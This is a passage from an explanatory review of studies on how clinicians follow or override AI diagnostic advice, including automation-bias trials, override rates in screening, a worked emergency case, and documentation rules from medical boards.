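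Three physicians scored the participants' reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These figures cover all six vignettes, but only three recommendations in the flawed set had flaws. If the three sound ones helped both groups equally, the loss on the three flawed ones was about 28 points.

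The course did not make these physicians immune to the errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unknown whether the course made them less vulnerable. It also had no group without AI advice, so part of the 14-point gap may be help that the second group didn't get, rather than harm from the errors.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140, an AI assistant followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it produced diagnoses in the background, but the doctor did not see them. The researchers could therefore count how often doctors made the same mistake as the AI without being influenced by it.

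| When the AI's main suggestion was wrong | Doctor saw it | Doctor did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 51 | 47 |
| Doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion | 29 (56.9%) | 19 (40.4%) |

Doctors made the assistant's errors in 57% of consultations when they saw its suggestion and in 40% when it was hidden (second column), presumably because a case that misleads a language model often misleads a doctor too. The 57% alone would therefore overstate how often doctors gave in to bad advice. The adjusted difference was 17.0 percentage points, with an interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so it could be due to chance. The design is still good because it includes this comparison and uses the assistant's own errors rather than ones planted by researchers.

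Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. Overall, these included the correct one in an adjusted 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The gain was largest in the hardest quarter of cases, at 43.9 percentage points, but accuracy was 7.7 points lower with the assistant in the easiest quarter. However, Cusacovich and colleagues defined a hard case as one that doctors without the assistant often got wrong. Some cases would therefore count as hard only because those doctors were unlucky, which exaggerates the pattern. The paper's listed affiliations include the assistant's manufacturer.

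### Experience helps, but not always enough

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written findings from 15 fictional breast examinations, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Each case had one version with a reasonable estimate and another with a badly wrong one, and each resident saw only one of the two. The table shows how often residents chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

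| Residents | Reasonable estimate | Wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 3 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Years 4 and 5 | 90.7% | 89.3% |

For cancers, the junior residents' accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. On a scale from 1 to 5, junior residents' median confidence in the wrong estimates was 3, and senior residents' was 1. The senior residents had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, so knowledge of the task, rather than knowledge of AI, probably protected them. The errors were also easy for them to spot, because the wrong estimates differed from the reasonable ones by at least 33 percentage points and the text already described what the images showed.

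Experience protected radiologists much less in a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among inexperienced readers, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

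The initial run of correct suggestions may explain some of the difference between the two experiments. Another likely reason is that the radiologists had to interpret images themselves, which makes advice harder to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. Clinicians may therefore be especially prone to accepting recommendations based on shortcuts, since the cue behind a recommendation is often harder to verify than the diagnosis.

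### Rare errors and real patients

Wrong advice was far more common in these experiments than would be acceptable in a product. It made up a quarter of the recommendations in the experiment with 220 physicians and half of those in the flawed set in Pakistan. The average effect of an AI system depends heavily on this share. In the Michigan trial, the standard model added 2.9 points and the biased models took away 11.3. If those figures held in practice, gains and losses would cancel out when about 20% of patients received biased predictions (0.8 × 2.9 is roughly 0.2 × 11.3). With heatmaps, the break-even share would be about 33%.

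A hospital's average diagnostic accuracy could therefore rise while a biased model makes diagnosis worse for patients over 80, so a higher average doesn't show that the model helps a doctor diagnose an 85-year-old.

Someone who sees three bad recommendations out of six may become suspicious, so errors could be easier to catch in these trials than in a clinic where they are rare. But participants also knew that no patient would suffer if they accepted bad advice. According to an editorial quoted by AuntMinnie, time pressure is likely to make errors worse in practice, while the Michigan researchers suggest that clinicians may feel more pressure to be accurate. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

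*Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* cites research in which vignettes worked as well as actors posing as patients, or reviews of medical records, for measuring the quality of care decisions. This supports using vignettes to compare groups of clinicians, but it doesn't show how a doctor will treat a tool after using it every day for a year.

Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring, but it comes from a trial that wasn't designed to show what happens when a chatbot is wrong. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some physicians received a chatbot's assessment of their patients. The researchers tried to tell from the physicians' notes who had received it, and did little better than chance. They call this compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's content. But if the chatbot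 and the physicians usually agreed, the notes would look alike whether or not physicians had copied from it.

### Withholding predictions that may be wrong

One proposed remedy is selective prediction, in which a system hides the predictions most likely to mislead and leaves the clinician to decide alone. The Michigan group tested it in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 259 clinicians in nine US states. It covered the same three diseases, but its main results concern treatment with antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) for heart failure, and steroids for COPD.

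The clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For three of those six, the model was wrong about at least one disease. A randomly chosen group of 125 clinicians saw every prediction. For the other 134, the system replaced the wrong predictions with a message that the model "defers to you". The table covers only the predictions the system marked for withholding.

| Treatment decisions | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
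|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patient needed treatment but did not get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patient got treatment without needing it | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong predictions led clinicians to give unnecessary treatment and miss needed treatment more often. When the system withheld its predictions and deferred to clinicians, unnecessary treatment returned to its rate without AI, but missed treatment did not improve. Of every 100 patients who needed a drug, clinicians left 31 without it when they worked alone and 42 when the system deferred to them. Missed treatment may be the more dangerous error in acute respiratory failure.

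Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the deferral to mean that the disease was absent. Participants had to tick a box confirming that a withheld prediction was not an opinion either way, but they may not have kept this in mind. Alternatively, the scores still on display may have drawn their attention to the other diseases. If the system displays a high score for heart failure and defers on pneumonia, a clinician may treat the heart failure and give less thought to pneumonia.

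The evidence that withholding improved accuracy at all is fairly weak. The paper compares each group with the decisions made without AI, and does not report a direct test of 55% against 50%. It reports that 55% was not significantly below 62%, but this does not show that accuracy fully recovered.

The system in the study also had an advantage that no real system has, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. They also hid a few correct predictions, which made up about 11% of those hidden. A real system has to estimate when it is wrong, usually from its own uncertainty. But a model that relies on a shortcut can be wrong with high confidence, for example if it gives every patient over 80 a high score for pneumonia. A system that hides uncertain predictions might therefore hide those for difficult cases and show the biased ones.

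Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 points among physicians. Withholding those predictions restored 13 of the 18 points for the first group and 2 of the 10 for physicians. Clinicians who had used decision support before returned to their unaided accuracy when the system withheld its prediction, and their rate of missed treatment was 2 points above its starting level, compared with 13 points for those new to such tools. Familiarity may explain this difference, but the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians, and the study was too small for formal comparisons between subgroups.

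### Reading the case first

Wrong advice still misled clinicians who saw the patient's information first. In the follow-up study, clinicians reviewed the whole case before any AI scores appeared, and wrong scores still lowered their accuracy by 12 points. The 220 physicians also had to open each X-ray before they saw the advice, and they did poorly when the advice was wrong.

Reading first is therefore not enough, although it may have reduced the harm. Neither study included a group that saw the advice first, so neither can show how much the order matters. Participants also did not have to record a diagnosis before the advice appeared. Requiring this could be a stronger safeguard, because a clinician who had written "no pneumonia" would have to change that answer to follow contrary advice. It would also document the clinician's independent judgment. However, a clinician who has committed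 to a wrong diagnosis may be slower to accept a correct recommendation.

### A second check on each recommendation

The team behind the trial in Pakistan has since tested a remedy, with more encouraging results. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. The rating averaged assessments by three language models from different families.

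Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The interval is wide, but the comparison is fair because both groups faced the same kind of errors and the cues were assigned at random. Everyone who got cues saw both, so the trial cannot show which one helped. The traffic light is more likely to have helped because it directed attention to particular recommendations, while the benchmark figure was the same for every case.

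A traffic light of this kind may work less well against shortcuts. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the three checking models were unlikely to share them. Models trained on similar records could learn the same shortcut and give a green light to the mistakes it causes. The 7.6-point gain is also in an overall score that combines sound and flawed recommendations, so it doesn't show how often, if ever, a red light on a correct recommendation caused a false override.

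In the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong advice most often when it came as a list of possible diagnoses, another format that could encourage a second look. Even when the explanation was correct, 63.3% followed the wrong first choice on the list, compared with 25.0% when the advice was a plain diagnosis. GPT-4 did not make the same mistakes in both formats, so differences between the cases may account for some of the gap. Still, the result gives no reason to think that listing alternatives protects against a wrong first choice.

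### Warnings and training

A general warning that AI can be biased gives clinicians little to act on. In the dog-breed study by Adebayo and colleagues, such a warning alone did not lead people to reject the shortcut model. The course in Pakistan was much more thorough than a warning, and its graduates still did worse when the advice was flawed.

A warning that names the shortcut should be more useful. If the Michigan participants had read that the model rated pneumonia as likely in every patient aged 80 or over, they could have checked the patient's age instead of interpreting a heatmap. For an 85-year-old, they would have known that the pneumonia score, like the drain detector's output, added nothing to what they could already see, and they could have disregarded that score when making their diagnosis.

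At best, such a warning could restore the accuracy clinicians would have had without the score, which in the Michigan trial would have meant recovering up to 11.3 points. The actual gain might be smaller, because it is hard to ignore a number after seeing it. In the follow-up study, clinicians didn't return to their usual decisions even when the system hid its prediction. Somebody also has to find the shortcut before anyone can warn clinicians about it.

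Training on a model's past errors could teach clinicians where it tends to fail. For example, a hospital could show its doctors ten patients over 80 with high pneumonia scores, ask for a diagnosis of each, and then reveal which patients had the disease. The follow-up paper cites research in which people learned from experience how far to trust an AI's stated confidence. Its own finding about clinicians who had used decision support weakly supports this. Ordinary clinical work is a poor substitute because a doctor may not learn for days whether a recommendation was right, and sometimes never finds out.

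## Deciding whether to follow, check further or override

A clinician who overrides more often accepts fewer of an AI's mistakes but also rejects more of its correct advice. Four numbers determine whether the result is better than always following the AI:

- a is the AI's accuracy.
- s is the share of wrong recommendations that the clinician overrides.
- q is the chance that the clinician's replacement for a wrong recommendation is right.
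- f is the share of correct recommendations that the clinician overrides, or the rate of false overrides.

change in accuracy = (1 − a)·s·q − a·f

Suppose the AI is right for 90% of patients. The clinician overrides half of its wrong recommendations, replaces 80% of those with the right answer, and overrides 10% of its correct ones.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
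| Clinician overrides | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| Final decision is right | 810 | 40 | 850 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, even though this clinician is five times as likely to override wrong advice as correct advice, because correct advice is nine times as common. To break even, the clinician would have to override no more than about 4.4% of correct advice (0.04 ÷ 0.9).

The same reasoning applies to a single patient. If p is the probability that the advice is wrong, and q is the probability that the clinician's alternative is right when the advice is wrong, then following the advice is right with probability 1 − p and overriding it is right with probability p·q. Overriding is better only if p is above 1/(1 + q), which is 56% when q is 0.8. If the AI is right 90% of the time, exceeding that 56% requires a reason for doubt that is about 11 times as common when the advice is wrong as when it is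 right.

Suppose the clinician instead orders a test for the same 140 patients and follows its result, and the test is right 95% of the time whether or not the AI was. The final decision is then right for 943 patients. Testing first raises accuracy by 4.3 points, whereas overriding on suspicion alone lowered it by five, but it requires 140 tests.

### When one error is worse than the other

The formula counts all errors equally, which is often wrong in medicine. For example, an AI might advise against a scan for 1,000 patients with head injuries, ten of whom have a bleed in the brain. A doctor might then override this advice for five of those ten and for 99 of the other 990.

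The share of right decisions falls from 99% to 89.6%. But if missing a bleed is 100 times as harmful as an unneeded scan, finding five bleeds prevents as much harm as 500 unneeded scans would cause, and the doctor ordered only 99. At this ratio, a scan is worthwhile whenever the probability of a bleed is above about 1% (1 ÷ 101). A doctor should therefore be about 99% sure that there is no bleed before cancelling a scan the AI recommends.

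Overriding the AI in favour of the safer option needs much less evidence than overriding it in favour of the riskier one. Which option is safer depends on the patient. For example, moving a patient out of intensive care for a scan carries its own risks.

### Clinicians also reject correct advice

The trials of wrong advice measured over-reliance. Under-reliance is common too, and measured rates of false overrides are often well above 4.4%.

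Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked 13 ear specialists and trainees to diagnose 100 eardrum images, first alone and three months later with an AI's answers. The AI alone diagnosed 95% of the images correctly.

| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | Conflicting advice rejected | Right after rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
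| Professors | 78.7% | 89.7% | 34.2% | 42.3% |
| Senior residents | 65.0% | 93.8% | 16.0% | 46.7% |
| Junior residents | 54.4% | 86.6% | 20.3% | 16.7% |

Every group was more accurate with the AI's help, but none was as accurate as the AI itself. The professors were the most accurate on their own, but with the AI they did worse than the senior residents, who rejected conflicting advice half as often. The AI's answer conflicted with a clinician's first diagnosis in 499 cases. Clinicians rejected the AI's answer in 104 of them, and only 33 of those rejections ended in a correct diagnosis.

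The published counts imply that clinicians went against about 8% of the AI's correct answers and corrected just over half of its wrong ones. With these values, the formula gives a fall in accuracy from 95% to about 90%, which matches the clinicians' average. Some of the false overrides were not deliberate. In 33 assessments, a clinician who had first agreed with a correct AI answer gave a wrong one three months later, which the researchers attributed to ordinary inconsistency. The AI may look better here than it would in a clinic, because the clinicians typically spent three seconds on an image and the researchers had excluded images on which two experts disagreed.

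Similarly, *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) reports that endoscopists assessing Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, disregarded correct AI advice in nearly 16% of cases. Experienced endoscopists were the most reluctant to trust it. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), correct advice raised dermatologists' accuracy by only 3 percentage points, while wrong advice lowered it by 7.

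*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5% of the correct ones, or 13.1% if missing answers don't count as rejections. If 80% of their replacements were right, people with the 16.5% rejection rate would reduce the accuracy of any AI that is right more than about 71% of the time. Frequent rejection was sensible in the pilot, where fewer than half of the recommendations were correct, but it would be a bad habit to carry over to a more accurate system.

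Some studies show only that clinicians are reluctant to change their minds in response to AI. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024) gave 12 UK radiographers AI feedback on X-rays of the arm and hand. The feedback almost never made them want to change their diagnosis. The researchers treated the radiographers' own majority opinion as the correct diagnosis, so they could not tell whether this reluctance was a mistake.

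Under-reliance can also mean failing to check. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) showed 231 emergency physicians in Turkey 20 chest X-rays, then the AI's marking of each. When physicians had missed a subtle collapsed lung and the AI then marked it, they chose not to order a CT scan in 128 of 339 cases (37.8%). The researchers didn't ask whether the physicians now believed the AI, so some may have accepted the finding without wanting a scan. The figures are rough because 30% of the paired answers contradicted each other, partly due to badly worded options. The researchers used only images on which the AI was right, so we can't tell from the study how many unnecessary scans a less accurate system would lead to.

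### How often clinicians override AI in practice

In real use, the share of AI advice that clinicians don't follow ranges from less than a quarter to almost all. Much of the difference comes from the AI's purpose. A German breast screening programme used a system that warned radiologists when they were about to clear a mammogram it rated as highly suspicious. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 warnings they saw (52%). The 1,077 they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

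In Scotland, an AI checked mammograms that the usual double reading had already cleared. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers dismissed 1,290 of the AI's 1,345 flags (95.9%). Eleven of the 55 women they recalled had cancer. Reviewers most often dismissed a flag because the area had not changed since an earlier mammogram. Three years of follow-up are not yet available, so nobody knows how many of the dismissed flags were cancers.

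Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, studied past mammograms from women whose later health they already knew. Pairs of readers reviewed the AI's recommendations to recall women for more tests. They overruled 2,307 of its 3,124 recalls of women without cancer, but also 93 recalls of women who had cancer or later developed it.

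Of these 2,400 overrides, 96% were therefore right. They avoided about 25 unneeded recalls for each cancer they dismissed, so they still did net harm if delaying a cancer diagnosis is more than 25 times as harmful as an unneeded recall. This ratio is the least favourable estimate, because in 36 of the 93 women whose cancers were dismissed, the AI had marked the wrong place and a recall might not have found the cancer. Excluding those women, the ratio is about 40 to one.

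Outside screening, reviewers have judged clinicians less favorably. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) examined 461 visits to an online urgent care clinic. The physician's decisions differed from the AI's in 43.2% of visits. In 111 of these, reviewers gave the two different ratings and judged at least one inadequate or potentially harmful. They preferred the AI's decisions in 64% of these 111 visits and the physician's in 36%.

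Not all of those differences were overrides, because physicians had to scroll down to see the advice and may not have done so. The reviewers also knew which recommendations came from the AI. K Health, which developed the AI, funded the study, and some of its staff took part in the reviewing.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a 2026 randomised trial, experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which a language model had warned that something in the clinician's notes was wrong or harmful. They rated 91.8% of the model's outputs as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians ignored the advice in 23.2% of cases and followed only part of it in 57.3%. The experts considered the clinician's decision justified in 28.4% of all 1,000 cases, including those where the clinician followed the advice, so this figure is not the share of overrides that were justified.

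The override rate depends on how disagreement is defined. The 2026 review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 online visits in which clinicians chose the AI's first diagnosis 60.9% of the time and a diagnosis somewhere on its list 84.2% of the time. The override rate is therefore 39% if an override means choosing anything other than the AI's first diagnosis, or 16% if it means choosing a diagnosis that isn't on the list.

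### How drug alerts compare

Hospitals have recorded overrides of drug alerts, which warn doctors that a prescription may harm the patient, for much longer than overrides of AI recommendations. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts. Reviewers judged 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. Overrides of allergy alerts were usually appropriate (63.4% to 100%), while the range for drug interaction alerts was 0% to 95%.

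Most drug alerts apply a fixed rule and state it. A doctor who sees that an alert fired because of a recorded penicillin allergy can appropriately override it if the patient has since taken the drug without trouble, even though the alert applied its rule correctly. An AI diagnosis, by contrast, is either right or wrong for the patient, and the doctor often can't see what produced it. High approval rates for some drug-alert overrides are therefore no evidence that clinicians are usually right when they override an AI.

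Many logged alert overrides are decisions to check further. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 63% of those overrides, their selected reason was that they would repeat the measurement or review the chart.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how repeated false alarms can make overriding automatic, so that clinicians also dismiss the alerts that matter. An AI that often raises false alarms could have the same effect.

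### Grounds for an override, from strongest to weakest

Some reasons for an override are evidence about the patient that supports a different answer, while others only suggest that the AI's answer is less reliable than usual.

1. The clinician knows a relevant fact that the model lacked. In the online clinic, physicians did better than the AI when patients changed their story during the call, or when an eye looked different on video from its description in the questionnaire. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence* (2025), critical care physicians agreed with 65% of a language model's recommendations although 95% matched the guidelines, and they found important clinical information missing in six of 20 cases. A fact of this kind can justify an override directly, but only if it would change the answer. Earlier mammograms were available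 for 75% of the women whose cancers the readers in the study by Warren and colleagues dismissed, compared with about half of all the cases they reviewed. An unchanged image probably reassured them too much.

2. The model received or misread an input. The weight may be in pounds instead of kilograms, or the blood result may belong to someone else. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of 16 Kenyan clinics, the model's inventions were mostly wrongly expanded abbreviations and drug names. A wrong input cancels the recommendation without showing that the opposite is true. The clinician should correct the input and run the model again, since the answer may stay the same.

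3. The patient is unlike those on whom developers tested the model. Its published accuracy may then not apply, but the clinician doesn't know in which direction it errs. Only 0.9% of the images used to train the AI in the study by Warren and colleagues came from Siemens machines. On Siemens images, the workflow with AI detected 5.7 percentage points fewer cancers than two human readers did, though with only 35 cancers the difference could be chance. This ground supports giving the advice less weight and looking for other evidence.

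4. The model has a known shortcut, and its cue is present. This is more specific, because the clinician knows which way the cue pushes. Surgical ink makes a melanoma alarm less credible and leaves an all-clear largely intact. For some shortcuts the absence of the cue matters as well, as when a model clears a patient who has no chest drain. The clinician should go back to the estimate that the rest of the evidence supports.

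5. The explanation looks odd. A heatmap over a tube or a reason that doesn't fit the patient is only weak evidence of a shortcut. It is a good reason to look at the image or chart again, and a poor reason to change a treatment.

6. The clinician simply disagrees. How much this is worth depends on who is usually right. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and the doctor 80%, on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the doctor is right with probability 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%. Disagreement has still raised the probability that the AI is wrong from 10% to 31%, which can justify a test but not an override when both errors are equally harmful.

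The order of the third and fourth grounds can vary by case. A well-documented shortcut is a stronger reason for doubt than a slight age difference between the patient and the people the model was tested on. But if the model was tested only on adults and the X-ray is of a child, that is a stronger reason than an unconfirmed report that the model relies on chest drains. Several weak grounds can also add up to a stronger one if they are independent. An odd heatmap and a known shortcut may not be, because the same visible tube may explain both.

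### One patient with a possible collapsed lung

Tom, 24, arrives at an emergency department with sudden pain on one side of his chest. He is slightly breathless but stable. The AI classifies his X-ray as showing no collapsed lung. He has no chest drain, and the hospital has warned staff that the model may rely on drains to detect a collapsed lung. The doctor sees no collapse either, but ribs hide part of the top of the lung. From his symptoms and her own reading of the image, she puts the probability of a collapse at 20%.

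How much the all-clear should lower this figure depends on the model. Suppose a sound model detects 80% of collapses as subtle as this one would be and correctly clears 95% of patients without a collapse. A model that detects only drains clears every patient who has no drain.

| What the doctor believes about the model | Probability of a collapse after the all-clear |
|---|---|
| It is sound | 5% |
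| It is equally likely to be sound or a drain detector | 13% |
| It is a drain detector | 20% |

No row goes above 20%. The shortcut removes some or all of the reassurance the all-clear would have given, but it is not evidence that Tom's lung has collapsed.

She can send Tom home, order a CT scan, or override the AI and treat him for a collapsed lung. Treating him now would be wrong at least four times out of five, and inserting a drain is invasive. Suppose she considers a missed collapse nine times as harmful as an unneeded scan. Scanning is then better than sending him home if the probability of a collapse is above 10% (1 ÷ (1 + 9)). An all-clear from a sound model would have put Tom below 10%. But she thinks there is an even chance that the model detects drains rather than collapsed lungs, which puts his probability at 13%, so she orders the scan.

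The scan is useful because it does not depend on the suspected cue. Running the same model again would not help, and a second model trained on similar X-rays might rely on the same cue. A radiologist who reads the X-ray without seeing the AI's answer would be a more independent check, though the ribs would obscure their view too. If the scan shows a collapse, the doctor overrides the AI on that evidence. If the lung is intact, she accepts the all-clear and looks for another cause of the pain.

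With these figures, knowing for certain that the model was only detecting drains would change her decision only if her first estimate was between 10% and about 35%. If her first estimate was 5%, Tom would already be below the threshold for a scan, and she could send him home without relying on the AI. If it was 60%, even a sound model's all-clear would leave the probability at 24%, and she would order the scan anyway.

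Tom is also stable enough to wait. If he were deteriorating quickly, the harm of delay could justify treating him at a much lower probability than usual, and the AI's answer would deserve little weight, whatever it was.

### Should clinicians override a more accurate AI?

The case against overriding gets stronger as AI improves. If the AI in the first example were right 98% of the time instead of 90%, the clinician would have to keep false overrides below 0.8% to break even. No group in the studies of rejected advice came close to that rate. In the ear study, every clinician group would have done better by copying the AI's answers.

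The German screening data support the same conclusion. Radiologists sent 8,032 mammograms for further discussion although the AI had tagged them as normal, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses, or one cancer for every 95 women recalled. Among women recalled after a radiologist accepted an AI warning, more than one in three had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% in the actual programme, and recalls would have been 15% lower. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so these comparisons depend on statistical adjustment.

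One argument for overriding is that an AI's average accuracy may not hold for the patient in question. A doctor who always deferred to the drain detector because of its 96.2% accuracy would miss every untreated collapse. Accuracy can also change when a system moves to a new hospital. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that Google's mammography AI detected 54.1% of cancers in past images, including those found up to 39 months later, while the first human reader detected 43.7%. When the researchers installed it at 12 sites, the new images differed enough that it needed a new threshold for raising an alarm.

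Some AI advice is also dangerous. In the Kenyan clinics, the language model's guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of the records, yet reviewing physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8%. Sixty-seven of these recommendations remained in the final notes when clinicians should have overridden them. Clinicians also left their notes unchanged in 62% of all encounters, so they were not acting on some useful advice either.

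The two sides disagree less when overrides based on evidence are considered separately from those based only on a doctor's disagreement with the AI. Where a hospital has compared an AI with its doctors on similar patients and the AI was clearly better, a doctor's unexplained disagreement is a weak reason to overrule it. A ban on overrides would go too far, because it would also stop the doctor who can see that the eye on the video doesn't match the questionnaire. Under a more defensible rule, clinicians could override the AI because of a specific fact about the patient, but would be asked to check first if they only doubted the model. That should reduce false overrides without losing many correct ones, but only where clinicians have the time and the tests to check.

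## Recording an override in the medical record

Clinicians keep medical records mainly so that whoever treats the patient next knows what happened and why. Suppose Tom, the 24-year-old whose X-ray the AI cleared, turns out to have a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). A night doctor who finds "no pneumothorax" in the AI's report and a collapsed lung in the notes needs to know which to act on. Hospitals also use records to review the quality of care, and medical boards and courts use them as evidence of what a clinician knew at the time.

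### What the record holds about AI

An AI recommendation can be recorded in the clinician's note, in a stored copy of the output, and in the audit log. The audit log automatically records what the system displayed, to whom and when, and what the user did next.

| | What it can show | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's note | Findings, reasoning and plan | The AI's advice, if the clinician left it out |
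| Stored output | The score, heatmap or text | The model's version and the data it received |
| Audit log | Who opened the result, when, and what they did next | Whether they read it properly, and why they acted |

The audit log may be the only evidence that a clinician saw the recommendation. If the AI's recommendation for Tom appeared at 14:12, and his doctor opened it at 14:20 and ordered a CT scan at 14:31, she probably took it into account. If she ordered the scan at 14:05, before the recommendation appeared, she can't have been responding to it.

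Nobody can reliably recreate a model output that is missing from the record. Suppose version 4.2 of the model gave Tom's X-ray a score of 0.06 for a collapsed lung, and a week later the developer replaced it with a version that gives the same image 0.40. A reviewer who reruns the X-ray will wonder why the doctor wrote that the model had given an all-clear. Language models are even harder to check this way, because the same version can give different answers to the same question.

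In a US lawsuit, the patient's lawyers can ask for stored outputs and audit logs as well as the notes, and a judge settles disputes over what the hospital must hand over. A clinician should therefore assume that someone may compare the times in the note with those in the log.

### What boards and laws ask for in December 2026

The most specific American guidance is *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), from the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose member boards license and discipline doctors. Under this guidance, physicians who depart from an AI's recommendation "should document the rationale behind the deviation" and be ready to defend the decision if the patient does badly. The reason should generally be that following the recommendation would not have met the standard of care, the conduct the law expects of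 a reasonable clinician in the same circumstances. That is too narrow for some sensible overrides, such as choosing the AI's second-ranked treatment when both options are acceptable and the patient prefers it.

The report's advice is nonbinding, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. FSMB's *Public Policy Compendium* still lists the report as a current policy. FSMB's *New Workgroup on Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Practice* (2026) announces a group that will, among other tasks, identify best practices for documentation. The group's report is due in April 2027, according to BOC's *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026), slides in which an FSMB lawyer gives personal views.

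Texas has binding rules, but they concern records that AI helps to write. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since 1 September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis only if they review "all records created with artificial intelligence" to the state medical board's standards. They must also tell patients they use it. The maximum civil penalty is $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a knowing one, and regulators can suspend or revoke a licence after three violations.

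The Texas Medical Board's standards are in its rule *Medical Records*, which requires a "complete, contemporaneous, and legible" account of each visit, including the diagnosis and the plan. Neither text mentions overrides, so a Texas doctor who rejects an AI's advice has no express duty to record the disagreement, though she must still record her diagnosis and plan.

New Mexico and California have taken a similar approach. The New Mexico Medical Board's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Medical Practice* (2024), revised in August 2025, makes licensees responsible for decisions that AI influences and requires them to tell patients about its use. Violations can lead to discipline, but the policy does not call for a written reason for an override. California's AB 1979 will require hospitals and clinics to take reasonable steps to protect clinicians' independent judgment when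 AI informs care. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), which covers the July draft, lists no duty to record overrides.

New Zealand's guidance comes closest to the FSMB's. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026) asks doctors to note the use of AI whenever it influences a clinical decision. If they do not follow a recommendation and this has significant implications for care, they "should" include their reasoning in the patient's notes, so they need not explain trivial disagreements. This wording is weaker than the same document's statement that doctors "must" explicitly inform patients about high-risk AI that influences clinical decisions.

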